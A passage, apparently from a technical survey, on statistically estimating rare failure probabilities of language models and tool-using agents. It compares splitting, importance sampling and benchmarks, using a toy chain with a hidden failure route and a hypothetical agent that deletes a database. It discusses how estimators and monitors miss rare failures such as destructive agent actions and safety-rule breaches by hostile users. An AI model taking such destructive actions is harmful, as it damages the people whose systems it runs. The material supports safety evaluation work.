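The 95% confidence interval usually extends a factor of about 1.4 either way, from roughly 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. In 400 repeats, about 20 intervals should miss the true value, split fairly evenly between too high and too low. Anything from 12 to 28 misses is consistent with 95% coverage. The average of the 400 estimates has a standard error of only 0.8%, so the evaluator would probably detect a bias of 3% or more. An ordinary computer can quickly run the 3.6 million short random walks in the experiment.

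The experiment can also show that an interval is wrong even when the estimate is correct. With the idealised adaptive-splitting formula, only about 324 of the 400 intervals would contain p, instead of the expected 380.

### Adding the hidden route

With the hidden route at the first action, p rises to 1.29 × 10⁻⁵. About 99% of repeats miss the route and give estimates of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 4.5 times too low, with the same tight interval as before.

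In the other 1% of repeats, a starting run jumps to failure and counts as passing every level. About 200 runs pass the first level normally, so the algorithm makes about five copies of the jump at the next level, then about 20 at the level after that. The estimates from these repeats are about 10⁻³, give or take a half, nearly 80 times too high. The average over all repeats is still right, since 0.99 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the coverage is close to zero.

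The probability that all twenty repeats miss the hidden route is 0.82. The table shows what an evaluator would see, assuming each repeat that finds the route gives an estimate of 10⁻³.

| Repeats, out of 20, that find the hidden route | Chance | Average estimate | Average divided by the true p | Measured relative mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 | 295 |
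| 2 | 1.6% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 | 590 |

No row has an average near the true value p. An interval built from the spread of the 20 estimates, instead of the estimator's own intervals, would do little better. When all 20 miss the route, the estimates are close together and the interval runs from about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. The interval is wide enough to contain p only when one of them finds the route, so it would cover p about 18% of the time.

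The problem is obvious when p is known, because all 20 intervals fall below it. Otherwise, the same 20 estimates would look like strong evidence for a wrong answer.

The evaluator needs about 300 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the route at least once. These repeats contain 300,000 starting runs, the same number the rule of three gives for an event with probability 10⁻⁵, so splitting saves nothing here.

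### Apparent bias in larger simulations

Statisticians call this pattern apparent bias. The estimator is unbiased, but its average depends on rare, very large estimates that seldom appear in the runs made. The most detailed demonstration is in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, which simulates a particle moving at random in a landscape with two deep valleys connected by an upper and a lower channel. The particle starts near one valley, and the rare event is that it reaches the other before falling back.

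The researchers ran adaptive splitting with 100 particles, discarding at least one at each step, and compared three progress scores: the distance from the starting valley, the closeness to the target valley, and the particle's horizontal position. They repeated each setting up to 6 million times at three temperatures, with true probabilities between roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰. The confidence intervals for the three scores overlapped after enough repeats, as they should for an unbiased estimator, but after fewer repeats they did not, and a reader would have concluded that some of the scores gave biased results. At a still lower temperature, the three intervals did not overlap even after 6 million repeats.

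Removing the largest estimates shows what carried the averages. These are the results at the coldest of the three temperatures.

| Progress score | Average of 6 million estimates | Average without the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Closeness to the target | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When the score was closeness to the target, 1 in every 6,000 repeats accounted for more than 90% of the average, and nearly all of that came from 100 repeats out of 6 million. The average was still about twice as high as for the other two scores.

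The cause resembles the hidden route in the chain. About three quarters of the true probability passes through the upper channel. When the score was distance from the start, about half of the successful repeats used only the upper channel, and their estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the rest. When the score was horizontal position, only about 1 in 2,500 successful repeats used the upper channel alone. Those repeats gave estimates around 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times the true value. The typical repeat found only the lower channel and gave an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether the number of repeats is large enough.

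Some of the effect remains even with a perfect progress score. For the idealised algorithm with a very small p, the researchers show that the ratio of the estimate to p follows a lognormal distribution, whose long upper tail puts the median below the mean. With 10 particles and p = 10⁻⁹, the median estimate is about a third of p. With 100 particles it is about 90% of p, so adding particles removes most of the effect in this case.

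Millions of repeats also reveal coding errors. In a one-dimensional test with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the researchers' correct program gave nearly the same average with 10, 50, 100 or 200 particles. When they let copies restart from a point exactly at the current level instead of strictly above it, the average with 100 particles fell to 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A copy that restarts exactly at the level can end there too, and the program then multiplies the estimate by another factor below 1 without any progress.

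### Choosing an error measure

Evaluators often want a single measure of an estimator's accuracy so they can compare methods over hundreds of events. The usual choice is the relative mean squared error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)² over the repeats. In the hidden-route chain, its true value is at least 60, but in 82% of experiments with 20 repeats, the measured value is about 0.6, a hundred times too small. Yang and colleagues avoid this measure because finite samples may miss the rare, large errors that dominate it.

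Relative mean squared error also penalizes underestimates only lightly. An estimator that always returns zero scores 1, the same as one that is always too high by a factor of two. Naive Monte Carlo scores about 1/(np), which exceeds 1 whenever the expected number of failures is below one. With 10,000 runs and an event of probability 10⁻⁶, it scores about 100, so always reporting zero scores better than running the test.

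Yang and colleagues use quantile log error instead. They measure each repeat's error as the distance between the estimate and the true probability in orders of magnitude, |log₁₀(p̂/p)|. The quantile log error is the value that 95% of the repeats stay within. For fixed-level splitting on the plain chain it is about 0.14, a factor of 1.4. With the hidden route it is about 0.8, a factor of six, and it barely depends on whether any of the repeats found the route. It is therefore a fair measure of the error a user will probably get from running the estimator once.

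Quantile log error leaves out the worst 5% of repeats and doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates. It is infinite if more than 5% of the repeats return zero. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues report an average quantile log error of 1.2, a factor of 16 in either direction, from 128 samples per estimate after training the altered model. By comparison, naive Monte Carlo needs about 300 million runs at p = 10⁻⁸ for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

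Parulekar and Liu wanted a measure that stays finite for zero estimates and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss, in its basic form, is

p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the true value p over all t between p and p̂. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to values of t near zero, and a larger α strengthens this effect. The factor in front gives the same relative error about the same loss for common and rare events. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite at p̂ = 0. An underestimate has a larger loss than an overestimate by the same ratio when α is above 1.5, and a smaller loss when α is below 1.5.

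The table gives the loss for an event with p = 10⁻⁷. The two rows with a shift use α and ε values from Parulekar and Liu's experiments.

| Setting | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, no shift (half the relative squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| α = 1.5, ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.96 | 2.96 | 334 |
| α = 2, ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.40 | 6.70 | 303,000 |

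The last column is the weak point. At α = 2, one zero gets the same penalty as about 45,000 tenfold underestimates, so the average over many events mostly reflects the number of zeros. The penalty for a zero also depends on ε, which the evaluator picks, and on p. For an event with p = 10⁻⁹, it drops to that of about 3,000 tenfold underestimates. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the ranking of methods stayed the same on their data. An evaluator with different data should repeat that check or report the share of zeros separately.

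Another advantage of this loss is that an evaluator who is unsure of p minimises its expected value by reporting the average of the values they think possible. With squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best report can be much lower than the average. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the report that minimises the expected squared log error is 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times lower.

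The choice of α changed which method scored better. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with quadratic logit decomposition, a method from Wu and Hilton that recombines parts of a model's internal activations to create many artificial samples. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. At α = 1.5, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its overestimates helped it avoid the heavy penalty for underestimates.

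A method that tends to overestimate may well be the better choice for a safety assessment. But it is safe only while it keeps overestimating, and a loss averaged over 256 tokens can't guarantee that for the next event. An upper confidence bound with measured coverage addresses the risk of underestimation more directly.

### Splitting methods tested on language models

Researchers have tested several methods of the splitting family on language models, and nearly all the published evidence concerns the accuracy of point estimates.

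Parulekar and Liu's Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting works on the vector of activations just before the model's output layer. It collects these vectors for ordinary inputs, fits a heavy-tailed probability distribution to them, and runs adaptive splitting on samples from the fitted distribution. The score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the best other token. At each level, random moves guided by the shape of the fitted distribution separate the copies.

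For a fixed token, repeated runs gave similar answers. The error varied much more between tokens, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced mainly to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real activations. Every repeat shares that mismatch, so an interval built from the spread between repeats would be narrow and often miss the true value. They did not report a coverage test, and they describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. They estimated a relative error of about 48% for the rarest reference values, at 10⁻⁹.

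**Weighted Ensemble**, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generates many responses in parallel from the unaltered model and pauses at set points. At each pause, it groups partial responses that should have similar chances of ending in the rare event, using the model's internal representations early on and the score that defines the event later. It then gives each group about the same number of copies and adjusts the copies' weights so that the group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the event.

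The main experiment used a small story-writing model and a classifier for toxic text. The researchers ran the estimator with 40 seeds, using 14,336 samples each time. The best versions of the estimator gave averages within 1% to 4% of the reference value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The data are too noisy to establish agreement that close. The reference value comes from about a million ordinary responses, of which about 13 were toxic, so its relative error is about 28%. The estimates from individual seeds had a standard deviation about 1.6 times their average, so the average over 40 seeds has a standard error of about 25%.

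The spread across seeds is more informative. The researchers calculate that the best version needs about half as many samples as naive Monte Carlo to reach the same variance. A few versions did worse than naive sampling, including one that used the toxicity score throughout. The best version rarely returned zero, whereas naive sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time. The researchers also proved that the estimate becomes normally distributed as the number of samples grows. It cannot be close to normal here, because it is never negative and its standard deviation is larger than its mean, so its distribution must be very lopsided. The usual 95% interval could easily have poor coverage at this sample size, and the main results include no test of that coverage.

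They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. They ran five seeds, which is far too few to measure coverage. For disinformation, where the reference rate was 2.6%, the better version of Weighted Ensemble averaged 2.2% with a spread of 0.5 percentage points. Naive Monte Carlo with 1,024 samples would have had about the same spread. Weighted Ensemble's advantage appeared at lower rates. For requests about illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, its spread was less than half that of naive sampling.

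**Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo.** *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trained twist functions to predict how promising a partial response is, and used them to decide which partial responses to continue. Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu and colleagues later published a version with adaptive levels for rare events, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) cites. The Weighted Ensemble comparison tested only the original version, which returned zero in about one eighth of the 40 seeds on the toxic-story task and in all five seeds for illegal goods. We can't infer the adaptive version's accuracy or coverage from these results. Yang and colleagues point out that training the twist functions requires examples of the failure, and finding those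 is also a rare-event problem.

RARETRAP (Eshra et al.) mainly reports differences in estimated probability between models and between prompt distributions, which do not show how often an interval contains a known answer. Its smallest budget is 200 evaluations. If an evaluator split these into four levels of 50 and one sample in ten passed each level, the relative error at p = 10⁻⁴ would be about 85% even with fully independent samples. The method's samples are correlated, which usually makes the error larger.

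*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, with a score that measures how close an input's internal representation is to those of known failures, to estimate how often a population of users, some of them hostile, would break a model's safety rules. Across settings in which at least 1 user in 1,000 was hostile, the average relative error was 2.6%. The reference values had 95% intervals of about ±28%, or a standard error of about 14%. An estimator whose errors were independent of the references' errors would typically differ from them by at least about 11%. The much closer agreement suggests that the estimates and references share data or assumptions. One possible source is the correction factor, which Wang and colleagues measure on labelled examples that may overlap with the data behind the references.

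SCARCE is also the only method here that has a finite-sample limit on its error. Wang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate is never more than 1/δ times the true probability, even if the evaluator stops early. With δ = 0.05, the factor is 20. The proof assumes that the estimate at each level is not too high on average, given the levels before it.

This limit applies to overestimation, so it supports a statement such as "the failure probability is at least one twentieth of the estimate", but a safety claim needs an upper bound on the probability. The hidden-route chain is well within the limit, since its estimates exceed 20p only about 1% of the time, yet the other 99% of its estimates are 4.5 times too low.

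| Method | Main evidence of accuracy | Evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting | Point estimates against counts from 4.3 billion samples | None reported |
| Weighted Ensemble | Averages, spread and share of zeros over 40 or 5 seeds | Large-sample theorem, no test in the main results |
| Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo | Not part of the Weighted Ensemble comparison | Not established |
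| RARETRAP | Comparisons between models and prompt distributions | None in the headline results |
| SCARCE | Average relative error against uncertain references | Proved limit on overestimates only |

### Coverage on agents that use tools

No published study appears to have measured the coverage of a failure-probability interval on an agent that uses tools. Højmark and colleagues compared estimates with measured solve rates for agents, but they studied bias and variance. Kim and colleagues did measure coverage, but on mathematics problems without tools. *Scoring What Matters* simulates intervals on synthetic data and describes the results as "not calibrated coverage claims for the language models".

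"Coverage" also has another meaning, which can mislead a reader looking for tests of interval coverage. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) defines "trajectory coverage" for agents that classify security events in several steps. At each step the method outputs a set of possible labels, and it covers a trajectory if the correct label is in the set at every step. This property describes the agent's answers and is unrelated to how often an interval contains the agent's failure probability.

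Cost is not a good reason for the gap. The maintenance agent's container task has a failure probability of 0.003 and a reference value from 34,000 runs. Fifty repeats of an estimator limited to 300 runs would take 15,000 runs. At ten cents a run, the repeats cost $1,500 and the reference $3,400. The evaluator could use the rule given earlier and reject the interval if seven or more of the 50 miss, though the reference value's 10% error would cause some additional misses. Fifty repeats would leave the exact coverage uncertain by several percentage points, but they would expose an interval like the one on the hidden-route chain within the first few repeats.

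## Checking independent estimators against each other

A coverage experiment needs a reference value, which the evaluator usually lacks for the agent under assessment. The evaluator can still estimate the failure probability p with two methods that fail for different reasons and compare the estimates. If the estimates differ by more than their errors allow, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both methods can make the same mistake.

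### The agreement test

Rare-failure estimates can be wrong by factors of ten, so it makes sense to compare two estimates by their ratio, or equivalently by the difference between their logarithms. Suppose an evaluator runs adaptive splitting on the maintenance agent ten times and importance sampling ten times, with fresh randomness each time. Splitting gives an average of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 30%. Importance sampling gives an average of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 20%.

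1. The natural logarithms are −13.12 and −12.68, so the difference is 0.44.
2. The standard error of a logarithm is roughly the relative error of the estimate. Independent errors combine as √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.36.
3. The difference is 0.44/0.36 = 1.2 standard errors. A 5% test flags differences above 1.96, so these two estimates pass.
4. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.44 ± 0.71, which means that importance sampling could typically give anywhere from 0.76 to 3.1 times what splitting gives.

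The evaluator should report the interval in step 4 along with the verdict in step 3, because the test passes almost any pair of estimates when their errors are large. The table shows how often the test would flag a real disagreement of a given size. The last column shows the same with both errors cut to 10%, which would take nine times as many splitting runs and four times as many importance-sampled runs.

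| True ratio between the two methods' typical estimates | Chance of a flag with errors of 30% and 20% | Chance of a flag with errors of 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 48% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 86% | Over 99% |
| 4.5 | 99% | Over 99% |

So the test in the example would miss a twofold disagreement about half the time.

The standard errors should come from the spread of the repeats, since single-run formulas can greatly understate them. Ten repeats only determine a standard error to within about a quarter, so a difference of about two standard errors is inconclusive. The evaluator should also average the estimates before taking the logarithm. If the mean of ten repeats has a 30% standard error, the individual estimates have a relative spread of about 95%. If they follow a lognormal distribution, averaging their logarithms would give a result 27% too low. Averaging first also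 works when some repeats return zero, but not when all of them do.

If the two estimates clearly disagree, the higher one usually deserves more attention. As with SCARCE, a non-negative, unbiased estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be too high, but no such limit applies to underestimates. There is little reason to average the two estimates until the evaluator knows why they differ. Sometimes the higher estimate is wrong because of a bug or a judge's false alarms, and reading the failing runs will often show this.

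### Mistakes that both estimators share

Suppose each method typically returns the true probability multiplied by some error factor, c₁ for the first and c₂ for the second. The difference between the logarithms is then

ln c₁ − ln c₂ + random noise.

The true probability cancels out of the ratio of the two estimates. If both methods underestimate it by the same factor, that error cancels too, and more runs won't reveal it. The test only detects errors the two methods don't share.

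On the hidden-route chain, splitting and importance sampling usually agree on the same wrong answer, about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 4.5 times too low. In 98% of comparisons between splitting with 1,000 starting runs and importance sampling with 1,000 runs, neither method takes the hidden route, and their estimates agree within their errors. The methods look independent because splitting copies runs and importance sampling reweights them, but both look for failures by pushing the counter up.

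A comparison is only as informative as the differences between the two methods. Five components matter most.

| Component | Mistake that both estimators make if they use the same one | A way to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress score or search signal | Both neglect the routes it doesn't reward | Base one on the files the agent opens and the other on the plans it writes |
| Altered agent | Both rarely produce the same class of failures | Alter one by fine-tuning and the other by a different system prompt |
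| Code | Both mishandle ties, crashes or weights | Have a second person write the estimator without seeing the first version |
| Failure judge | Both count the same false alarms and miss the same failures | Use a program for one and human readers for the other |
| Starting states | Both lack the same rare tasks or traits | Draw new tasks and new starting runs |

A new judge also changes the definition of failure, so a disagreement could come from the judge or from the estimator. The evaluator can separate the two by applying both judges to both sets of runs. If the estimates differ only when the judges differ, the sampling is probably not the cause.

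The score is the hardest component to vary, because an evaluator who builds two scores will tend to think of the same routes to failure both times. It helps to take the second score from another source, such as incident reports or a team that hasn't seen the first.

Naive Monte Carlo is a useful third method because it samples every route at its actual probability. In the hidden-route chain, 300,000 ordinary runs would contain 3.9 failures on average, compared with 0.9 if the other two estimates were right. Ordinary runs also limit how much both methods can have missed, even if none of the runs fail. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵ across all routes, including unknown ones.

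### Iterative Unalignment and a Markov chain method

Yang and colleagues compared two quite different estimators on events with reference values. Their comparison shows what an evaluator without those values would have seen. Their own importance sampler, Iterative Unalignment, trains an altered model.

1. Attach a small set of trainable weights to the original model.
2. Generate 128 outputs from the altered model. For each, compute a search signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, and a penalty for how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.
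3. Adjust the trainable weights to raise the signal minus the penalty.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, or relax it if they are more even than necessary. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in total.
5. Freeze the altered model, generate new outputs and compute the usual weighted estimate.

A yes-or-no check, separate from the search signal, decides whether the event occurred. For the Token Presence events, whose reference values come from next-token probabilities, the search signal is the average log-probability of the target token over all positions. This separation is useful for agents, where it is clear whether the agent deleted the data but hard to define a number for how close it came.

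For ten-token outputs of GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the trained sampler typically needed 349 outputs to get within a factor of ten of the reference probability in 95% of batches. Naive Monte Carlo would need 87 million. Including training, the sampler takes about four minutes of computing, while naive Monte Carlo would take nearly five days. The sampler needed fewer outputs than naive Monte Carlo in 230 of the 235 Token Presence settings compared, which had reference probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

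The sampler's advantage was smaller for events that require several tokens. When "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear in that order, an event with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the sampler used about one thirty-fifth of the computation of naive Monte Carlo. When the tokens could appear in any order, it used about one eleventh. For the most common ordered event, with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³, the sampler used about 60 times as much computation as naive Monte Carlo because of training.

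Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about agents. Yang and colleagues trained one altered model per event and drew all 500 batches from it, so the spread of the estimates reflects only sampling error. They also chose informative search signals to isolate the difficulty of training the sampler, but an evaluator of a real agent may not have such signals.

The other estimator, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), adapts a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. A rule that favours texts with extreme scores then accepts or rejects the new version, and the process repeats from the version that was kept. Running chains that favour extreme scores to different degrees, then reweighting all the texts together,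 gives probabilities under the original model. Dorman and colleagues tested the estimator on a small story-writing model, scoring texts by reading difficulty and by log-probability.

Yang and colleagues gave this method the same search signal as their own. For each event, they ran ten chains at ten strengths, plus some ordinary sampling, and allowed it 1.38 times the computation of one Iterative Unalignment estimate, including training. The table shows five Token Presence events for GPT-2 Small at ten tokens.

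| Target token | Reference value | Iterative Unalignment | Method of Dorman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| "sembly" | 1.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains found nothing in the last three rows because they made the event only slightly more common. For "atten", they made the event about six times as frequent as in ordinary output, whereas Iterative Unalignment made it about 15,000 times as frequent. If the chains had also raised the frequency of "iminary" sixfold, their 128,000 outputs would have contained between one and two examples on average, so finding none is unsurprising. Yang and colleagues used the same strengths for every event without tuning, and stronger settings might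 have done better.

The zero estimates came with no warning. Dorman and colleagues discard chains that fail the Gelman–Rubin test, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one. Yang and colleagues point out that chains can pass this test without ever reaching the event. Ten chains that all stay in ordinary text look much alike, so they can agree while all missing the event, just as different methods can agree when they share a weakness.

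The "atten" row is the most instructive for an evaluator without a reference value, because the two estimates differ by only about 1% and both are about 35% too low. They used the same search signal, which could explain the shared error, but the match may also be a coincidence. The chains' estimate rests on fewer than ten occurrences, so its relative error is at least 30%, and two estimates that noisy will sometimes land close together. Agreement much closer than the errors predict isn't extra evidence of accuracy.

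Estimators that use the same signal may not agree either. Yang and colleagues also used their signal to steer a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial outputs. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was slightly less efficient than naive Monte Carlo because the copying concentrated on a few high-scoring beginnings.

### Effective sample size

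Evaluators who use importance sampling often check the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. For weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw².

Ten failing runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one of them weighs 100 times as much as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on that run. A low value is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate.

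A high effective sample size is much less informative than a low one, because the formula only includes runs that the sampler produced. In the hidden-route chain, about 750 of 1,000 runs of the altered agent fail by climbing the counter, and they all have the same weight, 4⁻⁹. The effective sample size is 750 out of 750, the best possible, even though the estimate leaves out 78% of the failure probability. Only the 1% of batches where a run takes the hidden route contain the missing failures. In those batches, that run has a weight of 1, and the effective sample size drops from 750 to about 1.

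Averaging the weights of all 1,000 runs, including the safe ones, doesn't reveal the missing route. The average should be 1, because the original agent's probabilities add up to 1. On this chain it is still near 1, because the missing route holds only 10⁻⁵ of the total probability. The same will be true of any rare failure.

In step 4 of their method, Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size as a rough guide to the strength of the penalty. Once at least 10% of outputs show the event, they aim for an effective sample size of about a tenth of the number of outputs that show it.

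*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule for estimating how many runs a sampler needs, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If D is the divergence of the sampler's failures from the true failures, averaged over the true ones, and q is the share of the sampler's runs that fail, an accurate estimate takes about eᴰ/q runs. In the paper's experiments, the typical error was almost zero for samplers that had enough runs by this rule, while the others mostly gave estimates that were too low.

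The rule holds under mild conditions, including, roughly, that true failures have similar weights. On the hidden-route chain, D is 8.2 and the rule requires about 4,800 runs, but a batch of that size has less than a 5% chance of including the hidden route. The evaluator also can't compute D without examples of true failures.

### Comparing the failures themselves

Two estimators can agree on the probability while finding different failures. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the database with a direct command in one run per million and with a faulty script in another one per million. If splitting finds only the first kind and importance sampling only the second, both will give 10⁻⁶, half the true probability. The estimates pass the agreement test, but reading a few failing runs from each method will reveal the difference. The evaluator can sort the failures into types and compare each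 type's share between the methods, applying the weights to the importance sampling runs. If the methods have no types in common, the evaluator should add their estimates.

Xun and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of comparison. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and searched them for simple patterns such as profanity, a Chinese character or the same word three times in a row. From these they chose 21 tasks whose target behaviours have probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Each task has at least 500 true examples of the behaviour, with 250 held out for scoring. A sampler has to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses, and its examples should be as varied as the true ones.

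The benchmark measures the difference in two directions. One average is over the true examples and is large if the sampler would rarely produce some of them. The other is over the sampler's own examples and is large if the original model would rarely produce those. On the hidden-route chain, the first average is 8.2, but the second is only 1.5 even though the sampler almost entirely misses 78% of the failures. Some earlier work estimated such differences from the sampler's own output, but Xun and colleagues note that this can miss regions the sampler rarely visits.

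None of the tested methods was both efficient and faithful. The most accurate one collected true examples by ordinary sampling and fine-tuned the model on them, which requires the heavy sampling that rare-event methods are supposed to avoid. With 960 responses per estimate, its best version was still off by a factor of about four on average. More efficient methods, such as choosing among system prompts written by another model, levelled off at average errors of roughly 20-fold or more.

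These results look much worse than those of Iterative Unalignment, but that method receives a detailed search signal. Xun and colleagues did not test it, and they gave every method they did test only a yes-or-no label for each response. Most agent failures come with only such a label, so the benchmark is closer to an evaluator's real situation in that respect. However, its responses are at most 50 tokens long. Every method did worse on two behaviours that needed a model as judge and allowed up to 2,048 tokens, and agent trajectories are often much longer than that.

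### Bounds from both sides

Two importance samplers with too few runs will usually both underestimate p. Pairing a method that tends to err low with one that tends to err high is more informative, because the true value probably lies between their estimates. Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Roger Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this to estimate the probability of a dataset under a statistical model. That probability is a sum over all the hidden explanations of the data, much as p is a sum over all the trajectories that fail.

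The simplest version for agents uses an altered agent that fails with probability q. The lower estimate comes from ordinary importance sampling and is typically below the true failure probability p because of apparent bias.

The high side starts from failures of the original agent. For each, the evaluator divides its probability under the altered agent by its probability under the original. Summing over all failing trajectories gives the average of this ratio:

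Σ (original probability / p) × (altered probability / original probability) = q/p.

Dividing q by the measured average therefore gives an estimate of p. The measured average is unbiased but typically too low, so the estimate of p is typically too high. The earlier argument for unbiased estimates applies to the measured average, so the estimate of p falls below p/20 at most 5% of the time.

In the hidden-route chain, the low side gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ in 99% of batches. Suppose the evaluator also has ten genuine failures of the original agent. Most likely, two of them climbed the counter, with a ratio of 4⁹, or 262,144, and eight took the hidden route, with a ratio of 1. The average ratio is then about 52,400, q is 0.75, and the high side is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The true value of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ lies between the two estimates, and the evaluator can infer from the fivefold gap that the altered agent misses something.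 About 8% of the time, none of the ten climbed the counter, so the average ratio is 1 and the high side is 0.75, which is too high to be useful.

The failures have to be exact samples, meaning that each kind of failure occurs in the same proportion as when the original agent fails on its own. If the evaluator took ten failures from the altered agent instead, almost certainly all ten would have climbed the counter. The high side would then be 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, the same wrong value as the low side.

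Drawing ten exact samples at this failure probability takes about 780,000 ordinary runs, and counting failures in those runs would already give p to within about 32%. Grosse and colleagues avoided this by simulating the dataset from the model itself, so the hidden values that generated the data were already an exact sample. Zhao and colleagues applied the two-sided bounds to language models in their 2024 work on twisted sequential Monte Carlo, using them to measure how far a sampler was from its target in both directions.

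An evaluator can use the same trick to make validation cases for an agent. They run the agent once normally, then define the event from that run, for example as "the last command in the run is exactly this one". The run is then an exact sample from the runs in which that event occurs, however rare it is. If the low and high estimates are far apart, the estimator has failed on a case where brute force might have been impossible. This event is not the failure of interest. The search signal must also use only the command from the run.

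Even one natural failure of the original agent is a useful check on an importance-sampling estimate. If the agent deletes a database during ordinary testing on the same distribution of tasks, the evaluator can calculate the weight that run would have had under importance sampling and compare it with the weights of the altered agent's failures. On the hidden-route chain, there is a 78% chance that the natural failure took the hidden route, in which case its weight would be 262,144 times that of each failure in a typical batch. The comparison only works if the evaluator found the failure without using the search signal, because a monitor that looks for high scores would tend to find failures that the estimator already covers.

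## Carrying a validation result over to the agent being assessed

An estimator that is right on a validation case may still be wrong for the agent being assessed, because the two usually differ a great deal. In the container task, the maintenance agent takes ten actions and deletes the database in about 3 of 1,000 runs. Working for a real company, the same agent might take several hundred actions and delete the database once in a million runs, and no reference value exists there. The evaluator has to work out which differences could break the estimator and test each one in a case where a reference value can still be obtained.

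### Six differences that can break an estimator

An estimator can do well on moderately rare events and fail on the rarest ones. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was the most accurate of their methods overall, but Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest tokens it often finds no input that triggers the token, and so gives an estimate of zero.

Yang and colleagues warn that small mismatches can build up over a long trajectory, because an importance weight is a product with one factor per token. If the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the spread of the weights over L tokens cuts the effective number of failing runs by a factor of e^(0.0025L). That factor is 1.13 for 50 tokens, 148 for 2,000 tokens and about 70 billion for 10,000. An altered agent that differs from the original at only a few decisive tokens avoids most of this loss,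 but the evaluator has to know which tokens those are. Splitting has no weights, but on a long task the choice that decides the outcome may come hundreds of actions before the score moves. The deciding choice also came before the score moved for the reckless runs in the ten-step chain.

An agent has only a few ways to delete a database in a small container, but many more in a company's systems, including through backup scripts, shared accounts and cloud consoles. If failures split evenly among eight routes and the estimator finds only one, its estimate will typically be an eighth of the true value.

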